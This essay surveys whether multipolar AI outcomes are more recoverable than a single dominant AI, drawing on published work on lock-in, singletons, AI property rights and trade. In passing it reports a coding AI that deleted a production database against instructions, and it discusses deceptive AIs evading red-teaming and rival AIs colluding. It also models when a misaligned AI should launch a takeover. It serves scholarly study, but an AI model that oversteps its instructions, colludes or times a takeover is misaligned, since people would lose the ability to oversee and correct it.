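# Whether multipolar AI outcomes are more recoverable than unipolar ones

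## What it means for an AI outcome to be recoverable

Artificial intelligence could come to make most of the important decisions in economies, armies and governments, and people could lose most of their influence over their own future in the process. Writers commonly sort the possible outcomes into two groups. In a unipolar outcome, a single AI, or a single power that relies on AI, is dominant. In a multipolar outcome, several share that position. Much of the discussion is about which of these is more likely or less dangerous. A narrower question is which of them is recoverable, meaning that people could get back out of it.

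In one possible outcome, a single AI runs the world's power stations, factories, armies and courts. It keeps everyone fed, and it can detect and stop any attempt to switch it off or build a rival. To regain a say, people would have to persuade or defeat it, with nobody to turn to for help. In another outcome, a dozen AIs each hold territory, chip plants and fleets of robots. They trade, spy on one another and sometimes fight, while people own little and have no vote in what the AIs decide. People might regain a say by finding a patron among the AIs, or by trading their support to the weaker side in a dispute. They might equally die in a war that has nothing to do with them, or find that the AIs unite against them whenever they ask for anything.

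### Counting poles

The usual term for the single-ruler case is "singleton", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005). It means a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, internal or external, and effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. A machine singleton might only enforce a few background conditions and be barely noticeable in daily life.

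A pole is an independent centre of power. In international relations, according to the EA Forum (a discussion site of the effective altruism movement), a world is unipolar, bipolar or multipolar if it has one, two or more than two poles, respectively. The only pole in a unipolar world need not be a singleton. The United States was the only pole after the Cold War, but it was never a singleton because it could not remove the threat from Russia's nuclear weapons.

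*Multipolar Scenarios*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, defines such scenarios as those in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. Read strictly, that includes the present day and a future in which AI never has much effect. A more useful definition is a world in which several AI systems, or powers that rely on them, hold major power and none can overrule all the others. Two rivals are enough, but there may be a great many. The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) places multipolar worlds on a scale from an "AI-oligopoly" of a few competitors, which game theory can describe, to a vast population, which requires the tools of economics and evolutionary theory.

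Definitions of a multipolar outcome differ over how to classify AIs that cooperate. Suppose that a thousand AIs run on separate hardware, never fight and always act together. Counting machines gives a thousand poles, but by Bostrom's account there may be only one, which he calls a singleton. He allows that a singleton could form because all advanced individuals or cultures come to hold the same basic values, or because one self-enforcing moral code spreads to everyone. It can also contain an enormous variety of agents with different aims, much as a liberal democracy does. In *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call an outcome multipolar if several superintelligences shape the future, whether they cooperate or fight. *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form, has an ending in which the leading American AI and its Chinese rival come to terms and divide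 the world. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* classes that as a singleton story, but under Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's definition it could equally be called multipolar, at least while both AIs exist.

A careless count of poles can settle the main question in advance. If AIs that reach a lasting deal count as one pole, "multipolar" covers only worlds in which the AIs are at odds, which are the worlds where people can exploit their disagreements. The claim that multipolar outcomes are more recoverable is then nearly true by definition. If running on separate hardware is enough to make AIs separate poles, the claim must also hold for cartels of cooperating AIs, which makes it much harder to defend.

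The test that best fits the definitions above is whether a member of the group could break with the rest and survive. If it could, it is a separate pole, but if a standing arrangement would crush it, that arrangement is the agency at the top. Outsiders would find this test hard to apply, since peace between AIs might look the same whether it rested on an unbreakable pact or on a balance of power that could shift within a year. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* reports an increasingly intense debate over whether the present world is becoming unipolar, bipolar or multipolar, even though states are far easier to observe than private dealings between AIs would be.

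### What is regained, by whom, and by when

An outcome is recoverable if people who have lost most of their influence still have a realistic chance of regaining it within a stated time.

What people would regain depends on what control means. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) say in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most writing on loss of control never defines control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, people can be in control without commanding the AIs, and enough disruption can make them lose control even if no AI gains it. Control also comes in levels, so people can lose a lower level and keep the higher ones.

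The same paper summarises three mechanisms of disempowerment from earlier work by the philosopher Adam Bales. AIs may actively exercise power over people (domination), undermine people's power to get what they want (incapacitation), or take over the key role in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). Reversing one does not necessarily reverse the others. For example, a farming community that the AIs leave in peace, with its own land and council, has escaped domination and perhaps incapacitation, but it still has no say in what happens to the planet. Whether this counts as recovery depends on whether recovery requires a real share in the large decisions. The stricter definition, which does require it, better matches the loss at issue.

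Whether control has been lost also depends on whose control is meant. As Chin and colleagues point out, one group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. If a dictator rules the world through an obedient AI, the dictator has lost nothing. If a general then steals the AI and rules instead, the general gains a great deal, but nearly everyone else's position is unchanged. So "people" has to mean a large part of humanity, and replacing one ruler with another does not count as recovery.

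Whether an outcome counts as recoverable also depends on how long people have to recover. Suppose they had a 1 per cent chance of regaining their influence in any given year, regardless of what had happened before. They would have about a 10 per cent chance within ten years and about a 63 per cent chance within a century. Given long enough, almost any world in which people survive looks recoverable, unless its order is perfectly stable, as some expect a singleton's to be. Two people who agree on every fact about such a world can therefore disagree about whether it is recoverable, because one is considering a single lifetime and the other an unlimited period.

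Official definitions of loss of control differ on how hard it must be to regain control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared several. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which does not imply that the loss is permanent. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the same words and adds that the loss could be caused by one AI system or many. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) changed the criterion, so that regaining control must be "either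 extremely costly or impossible".

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its scheme on the difference between cases where recovery is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible. In the first, governments need plans for containing the AI and then removing the threat. In the second, such plans are useless once control is lost, and only work done beforehand can help, such as fitting energy systems with physical shutdown controls that stay in human hands. Gruetzemacher argues that enough of this work could turn an impossible case into a costly one. If he is right, the number of poles does not determine recoverability by itself, because two worlds with the same number of AIs could differ in what people had prepared.

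Gruetzemacher also gives reasons not to declare a recovery too early. A contained AI might leave dormant copies of itself on scattered devices and return when people relax their containment measures. Speed of repair is also a poor measure of success if the shutdown has wrecked the food supply and left no working government. Regaining influence for only a month, or over a society in that condition, hardly meets the definition.

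### Recoverable, safe and good

In this comparison, a world is safe if people are unlikely to lose their influence. Recoverability is how likely they are to regain it if they do. Let L be the chance that they lose it, and R the chance that, having lost it, they regain it within the stated time. Ignoring the possibility of losing it twice, the chance that they have influence at the end of that time is (1 − L) + L × R. In a world where L is 10 per cent and R is zero, that chance is 90 per cent. A world where L is 40 per cent and R is 50 per cent is far more recoverable, but the chance that people have influence at the end is only 80 per cent.

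The literature often fails to distinguish L from R. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that multipolar outcomes are safer for humanity because people are less likely to be disempowered in them. They argue in part that people might keep some influence as members of a coalition of AIs, which could also matter for recovery. But one could accept their conclusion about safety and still think that people who did lose power among many AIs would stay powerless. They also grant that people could become civilian casualties of a long conflict between AIs, and those deaths would be irreversible.

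Whether an outcome is recoverable is a separate question from whether it is good. A kind singleton might give everyone a long and comfortable life but never let people take back any decisions. Many people would call that outcome good, even though it is unrecoverable by any standard. Gruetzemacher notes in a footnote that a loss people can never reverse need not end in extinction or catastrophe, though he expects the result to be worse than it could have been. Conversely, a brutal and chaotic world of warring AIs might give survivors real chances to recover.

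Stix and colleagues rate loss-of-control scenarios by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Persistence is close to the opposite of recoverability, but interrupting harm does not undo it. They compare interrupting harm to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, which leaves the fallen ones down. Lacking a better measure, they also used the same estimate of economic damage for both ratings, so their chart cannot show whether the most severe losses are also the hardest to reverse.

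### Four cases

Whom the AIs serve may matter as much as how many there are. A human-directed AI does what some person or group wants, while a misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend. Either kind could exist in a unipolar or a multipolar outcome, which gives four cases.

A single human-directed pole might be a government that has absorbed the leading AI companies, as in the "positive" unipolar scenario in the essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated*. It could also be one person. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) considers an extreme case in which millions of superintelligent systems help one person seize power. Those systems would make up a single pole because they all answer to the same person.

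A single misaligned pole is the classic fear: an AI breaks out of its makers' control and leaves no one able to oppose it.

A world with several human-directed poles would look most like present-day politics. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a "Multipolar Strategy" that adapts Cold War deterrence, containment and nonproliferation to AI. States would remain in charge of their AI systems, though ordinary citizens may have little say in what those states do.

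The dozen AIs in the opening example are a case of several misaligned poles. This could happen even if nobody built them misaligned, since competition might gradually lead AIs that began by serving people to stop doing so.

The real world could contain a mixture of AIs, some loyal to people and others not. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use "aligned" to mean that an AI shares humanity's values, which is a much stricter condition than being human-directed. An AI that faithfully serves a tyrant is human-directed, but it isn't aligned in this sense because it doesn't serve anyone else's interests.

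The four cases are mainly meant to prevent lopsided comparisons. Comparing a misaligned singleton with a group of states that have obedient AIs changes both the number of actors and whether the AIs obey. If the group's outcome looks more recoverable, obedience may explain that better than the number of actors does. A fair comparison varies one factor and holds the other fixed. Whether AIs are likely to stay under human direction is a separate dispute.

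### What could count as evidence

Nobody has observed any of the four outcomes, so all the evidence is indirect. Philosophical argument can show which assumptions a claim of permanence or recovery depends on, but not whether those assumptions will hold for the AI systems people build. Formal models can also show what follows from given goals, costs and probabilities, and how much the result changes when one of these does. History can show how weak peoples have fared under one empire or between two, but the comparison with AI is limited because their rulers were human and usually needed their labour.

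Experiments on current models can show whether AIs check one another or collude in a given set-up, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that behaviour in experiments may not carry over to real use. Incidents with deployed systems can show what it took to stop an AI in a particular case, while people still held nearly all the power. Stix and colleagues mention a coding AI that wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions, after which its users easily regained control. Evidence of this sort fits the definition in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which says control fails once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. This is a much lower threshold than people being unable to regain control of the world.

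Scenarios, war games and surveys can show what informed people find plausible and where their stories become vague, which is quite early. Stix and colleagues searched 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate the economic damage. Four of those 12 ended in human extinction. The researchers excluded the gradual or partial disempowerment of living people as too uncertain, although a recovery would have to start from that condition.

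## Arguments that rule by a single AI would be permanent

Human regimes fall or change their aims because dictators die, their heirs have other ideas, armies mutiny and neighbours invade. Some writers argue that AI could remove all of these causes of change, so rule by a single AI might never end.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give a detailed version of the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the relevant tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by such AIs and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They argue that this would be feasible, but say much less about how likely it is. The philosopher William MacAskill restates and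 extends their argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought.

Both works use "lock-in" to mean an event that greatly reduces the number of likely long-run futures. It can happen even if someone still has the power to reverse it. For example, a ruler might be able to free everyone but never want to, and MacAskill regards cases like this as central. Lock-in also doesn't have to leave people powerless. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that it endorses, such as democratic votes. A permanent singleton is therefore unrecoverable only if the order it preserves gives people no say.

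### How an AI ruler could last

After an institution's founders die, their successors need to know what the founders wanted. A written constitution is a poor record of this, because nobody can ask the dead founders how a clause applies to a technology they never saw. With AGI, the founders could store an entire mind that understood their aims, and later generations could start it up whenever a hard case arose. MacAskill compares this to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, without needing the Supreme Court to interpret them.

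Digital copies can also stay exact. If errors strike each copy independently, the chance that most copies are wrong in the same place falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. If each copy of a bit has a 1 per cent chance of corruption between repairs, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 3 in 10,000 with three copies and 1 in 100,000 with five. An earthquake could ruin every machine in a building at once, so the institution would keep copies all over the Earth and eventually in space. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

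Exact storage does not guarantee constant behaviour. Working AIs have to learn about a changing world, and learning might alter their goals. Finnveden and colleagues propose several checks:

- For an important decision, the institution could start up a fresh copy of the original AI, which has had no chance to change.
- It could brief several fresh copies in different ways and have them discuss the answer, since a verdict that depends on the order of the arguments is suspect.
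- AIs that need long experience to do their jobs could work under supervisors that have seen less.
- Testers could put AIs through simulated crises and inspect their internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

If a line of thought still caused trouble, a sufficiently cautious institution could forbid it, even if that ended philosophy or technological progress.

If rulers did not die, another cause of change would be gone. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. It is unclear how much death matters on its own. Finnveden and colleagues cite a then unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which indicated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most dictators lose power in some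 other way before they die of old age. A long life would help a ruler much more if those other dangers were also gone.

MacAskill expects that most future beings will be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and that parents or governments may become able to choose the preferences of human children as well. He thinks a dictator with AGI is much more likely to have subjects designed to approve of him than subjects who secretly hate the regime, as many do in most fictional dystopias. The dictator would not need to spy on subjects who approved of him, and none of them would try to regain influence because they would not want it.

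The institution could watch people who kept their own opinions. Finnveden and colleagues estimated that renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, and they expected the price to keep falling. In an economy with far more AIs than people, assigning each person an AI guard would take only a small part of total output. Strikes would no longer threaten the institution either, because loyal AIs would do all the work it depended on.

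New technology has often upset old orders. The printing press, for example, helped Protestantism to spread. Such upsets would end at technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has invented every major technology. Outsiders have also ended regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other states defeated it, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies invaded. An AI that ruled the world would face no outsiders unless it met aliens, which is unlikely to happen in the next few million years.

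Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about storing goals and defeating opponents are solid. Because they cannot rule out every source of drift, they are less sure that the AIs would stay faithful. They also wonder whether a hack could do worldwide damage under centralised power but not in a more divided world.

The argument also leaves out the classic fear of a single misaligned AI. It assumes that the institution can build AIs that share its goals, and Finnveden and colleagues decline to discuss whether a world under misaligned AIs would be stable. It therefore applies most directly to a single power directed by humans. A misaligned AI that had seized power would have to make successors that shared its goals, and its own makers had failed to make an AI that shared theirs. It might find this easier than they did, since it could run exact copies of itself and would have no competitors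 to hurry it. The case for a permanent misaligned singleton is weaker unless we assume that it would find this easier.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler would not need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can at first be confident of staying in power for only 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, then use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on indefinitely. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

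Finnveden and colleagues described a similar process earlier and explained why it makes lock-in easier to begin. Rulers can spread the cost over centuries and develop the technology as they go. They can also put off deciding exactly what to make permanent, so even people who would never agree to fix their values forever might take the early steps.

If this is right, the point of no return could come well before anyone had the means of permanent control. People would have their best chance of reversing the takeover in the first decade, and that chance would fall with each round. They might not recognise how little time they had. MacAskill expects leaders in a period of explosive technological change to want surveillance and other protective measures just to get through the next few years, partly for good reasons such as preventing biological attacks. The same measures would help them stay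 in office afterwards.

MacAskill uses the figures of 10, 20 and 40 years as illustrations, not estimates. The process also works only if every round succeeds, and leaders who had secured a decade might spend it fighting among themselves. He allows that a world dictator might later choose to give up power, although he thinks dictators are more likely than other people to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. A dictator would also never have to hear an opposing argument.

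### Succession and the example of freer countries

In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues from twentieth-century history that a world government could make tyranny last. He asks whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived. Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war, and he sees every reason to think that Hitler would otherwise have ruled for life. In his view, bad government did not bring down the Soviet Union or Maoist China, since both regimes were very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death. They changed when new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised farming, and Gorbachev began moderate reforms that he could not contain.

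Caplan thinks the new leaders softened largely because freer countries existed alongside their own. Senior officials lost faith in their own system because they could see that people abroad were richer and happier. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it would then stop learning from other countries and might fall so far behind that those countries could remove it at little risk. Under a world government, officials would have no better system to compare with their own, and the government could stagnate without a rival overtaking it. Bostrom likewise notes that a bad singleton would lack the protections of a divided world, such as emigration and foreign intervention.

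Caplan put a 5 per cent chance on a totalitarian world government arising within the next 1,000 years and lasting for 1,000 years or more. He would raise this to 25 per cent if the number of independent countries fell to one, and lower it to 0.1 per cent if the number did not fall. The contrast is less informative than it looks, because a world government can hardly arise while the number of countries stays the same. The 25 per cent is more useful, because it means that even Caplan, who regards world government as the most dangerous political development to avoid, thought a united world would probably escape a tyranny of that length. He was not thinking of an AI takeover, however. He expected any world government to begin democratically, and he thought it highly implausible that one country could keep a breakthrough in AI to itself long enough to subdue the rest.

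The historical evidence is thin, and Caplan himself counts the collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one observation. He has since given an explanation of succession in which foreign rivals matter less. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, a blog post on George Orwell's novel *1984*, he argues that revolutions favour bloodthirsty true believers, while the stable regimes that follow attract cautious opportunists, who greatly outnumber the believers after two generations. He considers Gorbachev an opportunist who was too squeamish to return to mass murder when his reforms began to weaken his hold on power. Human officials could soften like this under a world government too. They could also split into factions, and Caplan says on the economics site Econlib that Orwell "grossly underrated" this danger to a ruling party.

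All of these weaknesses depend on human officials. Caplan warned in 2008 that technology might remove the weaknesses, for instance if a regime used brain scans to find secret doubters or extended its leader's life. Loyal AIs would remove them more thoroughly, whether or not the regime had rivals. A world divided between AIs would therefore also lose much of the protection that Caplan attributes to a divided world, because a prosperous neighbour cannot demoralise officials that never lose faith. Only the danger of falling behind rivals would remain.

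### Which mechanisms need a singleton

Of the mechanisms described so far, only the absence of rivals requires a singleton. Ten AIs could each keep copies of their goals, live indefinitely, design loyal subjects and reach technological maturity. MacAskill notes that an individual country could use AGI to lock in its own constitution, and that this could last indefinitely if the country kept a stable share of world power. People living under one of the ten AIs might find it as hard to remove as a singleton.

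Rivals would, however, make some of the mechanisms harder to sustain. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a dominant institution could use slow and wasteful methods to keep its AIs loyal, because it could stop anyone else from using faster but unreliable AIs. It could also halt research that might destabilize its AIs' goals. A pole that did the same in a competitive world might fall behind, like one of Caplan's isolated states. Rivalry could therefore bring back some instability, at least while one pole could still conquer or outgrow another.

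Defence dominance, where holding territory or power takes far fewer resources than seizing it, could end conquest. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. If defenders still had the advantage at technological maturity, attackers would have nothing left to invent, and MacAskill argues that a balance between several powers could then last permanently.

He thinks that star systems might be especially easy to defend, so whoever first acquired them, by arriving first or by winning an auction, might keep them indefinitely. The division could also happen soon after AI began to accelerate technology, since he estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. Finnveden and colleagues mention a related case, in which independent groups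 send out colonists in different directions and can never again coordinate as a whole, making the division into many powers permanent. Defence dominance would benefit people who still held territory of their own, but not people who had already lost everything, because no outside power could spare the resources to dislodge the AI that ruled them.

A treaty enforced by AIs could also make the relations between several powers permanent. Two countries would agree on terms and build all their military and police AIs to uphold them. Each would need to verify that the other's AIs had this goal, and MacAskill thinks future methods of reading an AI's internal workings could make this possible. Both might want such a treaty because it would let them avoid war. But if neither could break it and survive, the treaty system would arguably be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even though it contained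 two countries. Defence dominance is the clearer example of a permanent multipolar world, because each power remains independent but cannot conquer the others.

### Orwell's three superstates

In *1984*, three totalitarian superstates share the world and fight a war that none of them can win. Caplan's 2008 chapter treats this as another way totalitarianism could be more stable than it was in the twentieth century. Officials in each superstate would find only poverty and misery abroad, so comparison with foreigners would not shake their faith. Each state would have to keep pace only with two others that were also stagnating. Orwell adds that having enemies keeps up ideological fervour, so the three "prop one another up, like three sheaves of corn". Having three powers does not help their subjects, since none offers a better life than the others. Caplan thought secession was the greater danger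 to this order, because more countries would mean a greater chance that one would liberalise and make the rest look bad.

Caplan later questioned parts of the scenario in a commentary for Econlib. In the novel, the superstates fight a nuclear war and stop when a few more bombs would destroy organised society. He calls this "probably the least plausible feature" of the story, because the first leader to propose a ceasefire would probably be denounced as a traitor and each side would expect the other to cheat. In Orwell's account, the superstates also do not invade one another because they could not absorb the conquered population. Caplan replies that each already rules a great mixture of peoples without notable tension.

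These objections concern how the stalemate began and Orwell's cultural explanation for it, but they do not show that a stalemate would break down once it existed. Caplan gives a simpler reason it might hold, which is that nobody invades a nuclear power. He says North Korea's weapons let its ruling family ignore world opinion of its domestic policies, however backward the country becomes. This weakens his earlier claim that freer neighbours would eventually overwhelm an isolated state. An AI with a comparable deterrent could fall far behind its rivals and still keep control of the people it ruled.

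## Arguments that rivalry between AIs leaves people a way back

Bostrom observes that several things can limit the damage when one state in a divided world goes bad, and that none of them would apply to a bad singleton. Competitors may overtake the state, or foreign powers may intervene. Some of its people may emigrate. Knowledge from abroad may reach those who stay, and a more prosperous society may give them a model for reform or revolution.

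Bostrom was writing about states, and each protection needs further conditions to work in a world run by AIs. An AI that ruins its economy may lose ground to a more efficient rival, but neither that rival nor an invader would necessarily treat people any better. Emigrants need somewhere that will admit them, and people without factories or laboratories can do little with imported knowledge. A happier neighbouring society would not demoralise loyal AIs as it did the Soviet officials Caplan describes. The protections therefore work best if at least one pole is good for people.

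Some writers have looked for routes to recovery that would work even if no AI cared about people. These depend on what the AIs need from one another or from people.

### Sheltering under the AIs' law

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that people should worry less about sharing values with future robots and more about sharing a legal system with them. Someone choosing a country to retire in wants low prices, pleasant company and safety from theft, and has little reason to care what the locals believe. Hanson thinks that once robots far surpass people, people will be like those retirees, with few skills to sell but still owning property. The robots will respect that property, he argues, if they use the same law among themselves as with people. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that strangers need only be similar enough to us to use trade, contracts, law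 and treaties.

In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson argues that robots would have reason not to remove people's legal protection. He points out that a majority today could rob or kill everyone over 100 but doesn't. Organising the attack would take a lot of effort. It would also make the next such attack easier, so each member of the majority would have to fear being among the next victims. A group with ties throughout society would hear of the plan early, and could retaliate or suggest a different victim.

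*Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is attacked. To break it, plotters must win over members who together hold most of the power, and anyone they approach might report them. This protection fails if one agent is stronger than all the rest combined. It is also weaker if power is concentrated, because three agents that together hold half the world's power can plot more easily than millions can. People would therefore be less safe in a world with a dozen powerful AIs than in one with many more. Plotting is also easier if an obvious line separates the victims from everyone else, since each plotter can then guess whom the others will attack and need not fear being next. The essay therefore recommends a wide variety of robots and human-robot mixtures, to blur that line.

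Guive Assadi defends a recent version of the argument in *The case for AI property rights*. He estimates that Alaska is worth about $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could change the constitution to seize it and would easily win the resulting war. He thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards and the economy would collapse. AIs that owned property would have the same reason to leave people's property alone, even if people no longer did any useful work.

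Assadi recognises that AIs could instead respect only the property of a single superintelligence, of agents with superhuman skill at coordinating, or of AIs in general.

- A single superintelligence could arise if AI software improved itself explosively. He gives this a 5 to 10 per cent chance, partly because such an explosion would have to happen without large new supplies of chips.
- Skilled coordinators would still hide information from one another and struggle to bind their future selves. Even an AI that two parties built together to enforce a treaty might contain a back door. He also notes that Amazon coordinates far better than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet the man's property is safe.
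- A coalition of all AIs against all people is only one of many possible coalitions. He thinks it would become much more likely if people denied AIs any rights, as slaves have sometimes massacred free people indiscriminately.

The main reply is that AIs could uphold the law among themselves and exclude people from it. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares people to hens, whose eggs a farmer can take from his own barn without getting a reputation as a thief. AIs might also be able to inspect one another's minds for honesty, which people could not do, so people would be poor partners in any agreement. The page also imagines a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all of the big decisions. The human residents would surely end up in charge, though nobody can predict when they would revolt.

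This reply has some historical support. American law protected the property of white citizens for generations while it treated enslaved black people as property. Assadi argues that removing the Cherokees and other tribes from their land in the nineteenth century hurt the United States, because other tribes then distrusted American offers and the wars with them grew worse. But his argument requires that the removal also made white landowners fear for their own titles, and it did not. The line between people and AIs is at least as easy to see as the lines between these groups were. Assadi accepts that people would be in more danger if they suddenly met a powerful and sharply separate society of AIs, and he expects a gradual mixing of people and AIs to be much safer.

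The law is also limited as a way back because it protects whoever owns property at the time. It could help people who still hold land and shares when AIs take over the work, but it would protect the AIs' property from people who have already lost everything.

### Staying worth trading with

The lawyer Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein base their argument on trade instead. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they model a game in which people and AIs can each attack the other side or leave it alone. If both hold back, each gets 3,000 points. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if both had held back.

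They then give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. The two sides can now make small exchanges, each worth 3 points to both, as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 rounds each has earned 5,001 points, more than a surprise attack would have brought. Peace is now the best outcome for both, but it isn't the only stable one, because a side that expects an attack would still do better to attack first.

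The model ignores discounting, so it leaves out the possibility that a player may value later gains less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally only mean more rounds are needed, but this holds only if the discount is very small. If each round is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*) points, which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. An AI that valued each round 0.1 per cent less than the last would get only 3,000 points from trading, so it would do better to attack. The discount might well be small enough if the rounds were seconds apart.

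AIs might keep buying human labour even after they become better than people at everything. Suppose an hour of computing can produce either 1,000 units of research or maintenance for 10 server racks. The AI then gives up 100 units of research for each rack it maintains itself. If a person will maintain a rack for less than that research is worth, the AI gains by hiring them. Economists call this comparative advantage, and Salib and Goldstein think it could make trade worthwhile for much longer than most people expect.

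But the person also uses land, water and energy. If the AI could produce 150 units of research with them, it would gain more by taking them than by hiring the person, unless the theft led to large losses for the AI. Salib and Goldstein admit that the rights they propose "will do little good if human comparative advantage runs out".

The losses from fighting could still protect people who had nothing to sell. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each would expect to end up with 40 per cent, so both should prefer a deal that gives them more. By the same arithmetic, a weak side could get much less. If the AIs had a 99 per cent chance of winning and the war destroyed only 2 per cent of resources, they would expect about 97 per cent from fighting and would concede at most about 3 per cent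 to people.

None of this requires more than one AI, since the model treats all AIs as a single player. Rivalry could strengthen the argument, because people could refuse a bad offer from one AI and sell to another, and an AI that spent its forces attacking people would be weaker against its rivals. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a social contract for AIs and expects them to value the protection it would give them from each other as well as from people.

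Giving AIs rights could also make recovery harder. According to *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), some experts fear that such rights would outlaw the off-switch people need for dangerous systems. The paper proposes balancing the rights of AIs against those of people, as human rights law does when rights conflict. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to improve themselves, reproduce or keep their affairs private, and would make their other rights depend on not building up the means to harm people. These safeguards would work only while people could still enforce them.

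### Rivals that inform on one another

An AI that wanted people's trust could earn it by exposing a rival's plot, which would also weaken the rival. A commenter on *Prefer Law to Values* supports this with history, writing that elites used their power to cheat for 6,000 years and that people tamed them by making them compete with one another. Many competing AIs might check each other in the same way, but a singleton would have nothing to check it.

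Allison Duettmann, of the technology nonprofit Foresight Institute, argues in *Multipolar AI is Underrated* that a single organisation is easier for a deceptive AI to fool than a field of competitors, because it usually spends less on red-teaming, or attacking its own systems to find their faults. She notes that the public has often found problems in released models that the developers' tests missed. A commenter on her essay adds that people could trust a debate between two AIs more if their designs were unrelated, because such AIs seem less likely to collude.

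AIs' accusations against each other help people only if people can understand them, check them and act on them. An AI might frame an innocent rival, or two guilty AIs might agree to keep each other's secrets. After a takeover, people would probably lack the means to act. The AIs might still expose each other's cheating, but they would do so to settle their own disputes, and they might not treat cheating people as an offence. All the real cases in which outsiders have detected an AI's misconduct happened while people were still in control.

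### Attacks launched too soon

Rivalry could also make an AI attack before it was ready. Suppose an AI wants to take over the world and its goals are incompatible with those of every other AI. Waiting makes it stronger but also gives it more rivals. If its chance of defeating people is P, and N AIs, including itself, would then fight over the world with equal chances of winning, its chance of final victory is P/N.

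Suppose P starts at 1 per cent and N at 1. If P doubles every year while N grows by half, the chance of final victory rises by a third each year, so the AI should wait. It should attack after about seven years, when P reaches 100 per cent and can rise no further. If P grows by half each year while N doubles, the chance of final victory falls by a quarter each year, so the AI should attack at once, even though it has only a 1 per cent chance of defeating people. In this model, a slowly improving AI has more reason to hurry than a fast one. People might therefore see several failed attacks and tighten their security after each one.

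This result depends on the AIs being unable to share the world. If they could agree to divide it, or to pool their strength until people were defeated, they would have no reason to rush. The warnings could also mislead. An AI that wanted fewer competitors might arrange for a rival to carry out a moderately destructive attack, so that frightened governments would block new AIs but leave the existing ones running. A failed attack could also still kill many people. Duettmann points out that if one power merely seemed close to taking over, its rivals might strike first with weapons capable of destroying civilisation.

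A failed attack would be most useful as a warning while people still had the power to act on it. Once AIs ruled, an attack by one of them on the others might give people an opportunity, perhaps as an ally whose support could decide the outcome. Each AI would want to stop whichever one was about to win, and some might welcome human help. But rivalry would help people more in removing one AI ruler than in ending AI rule, because the AIs would have strong reason to unite against a plan that threatened all of them, such as shutting down the electricity grid.

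### Duettmann's wider case

Duettmann also has broader reasons to prefer a multipolar world. She fears that a single authority would impose its values permanently, stagnate as large institutions tend to, and attract ruthless people who would compete to lead it. One accident or theft could also affect everything that authority controlled. She acknowledges that a multipolar world has serious dangers too, including the spread of biological and cyber weapons, repeated attempts at takeover, and races in which competitors act in ways that harm everyone. She concludes only that a multipolar world might be the lesser evil and that it deserves more study than it gets.

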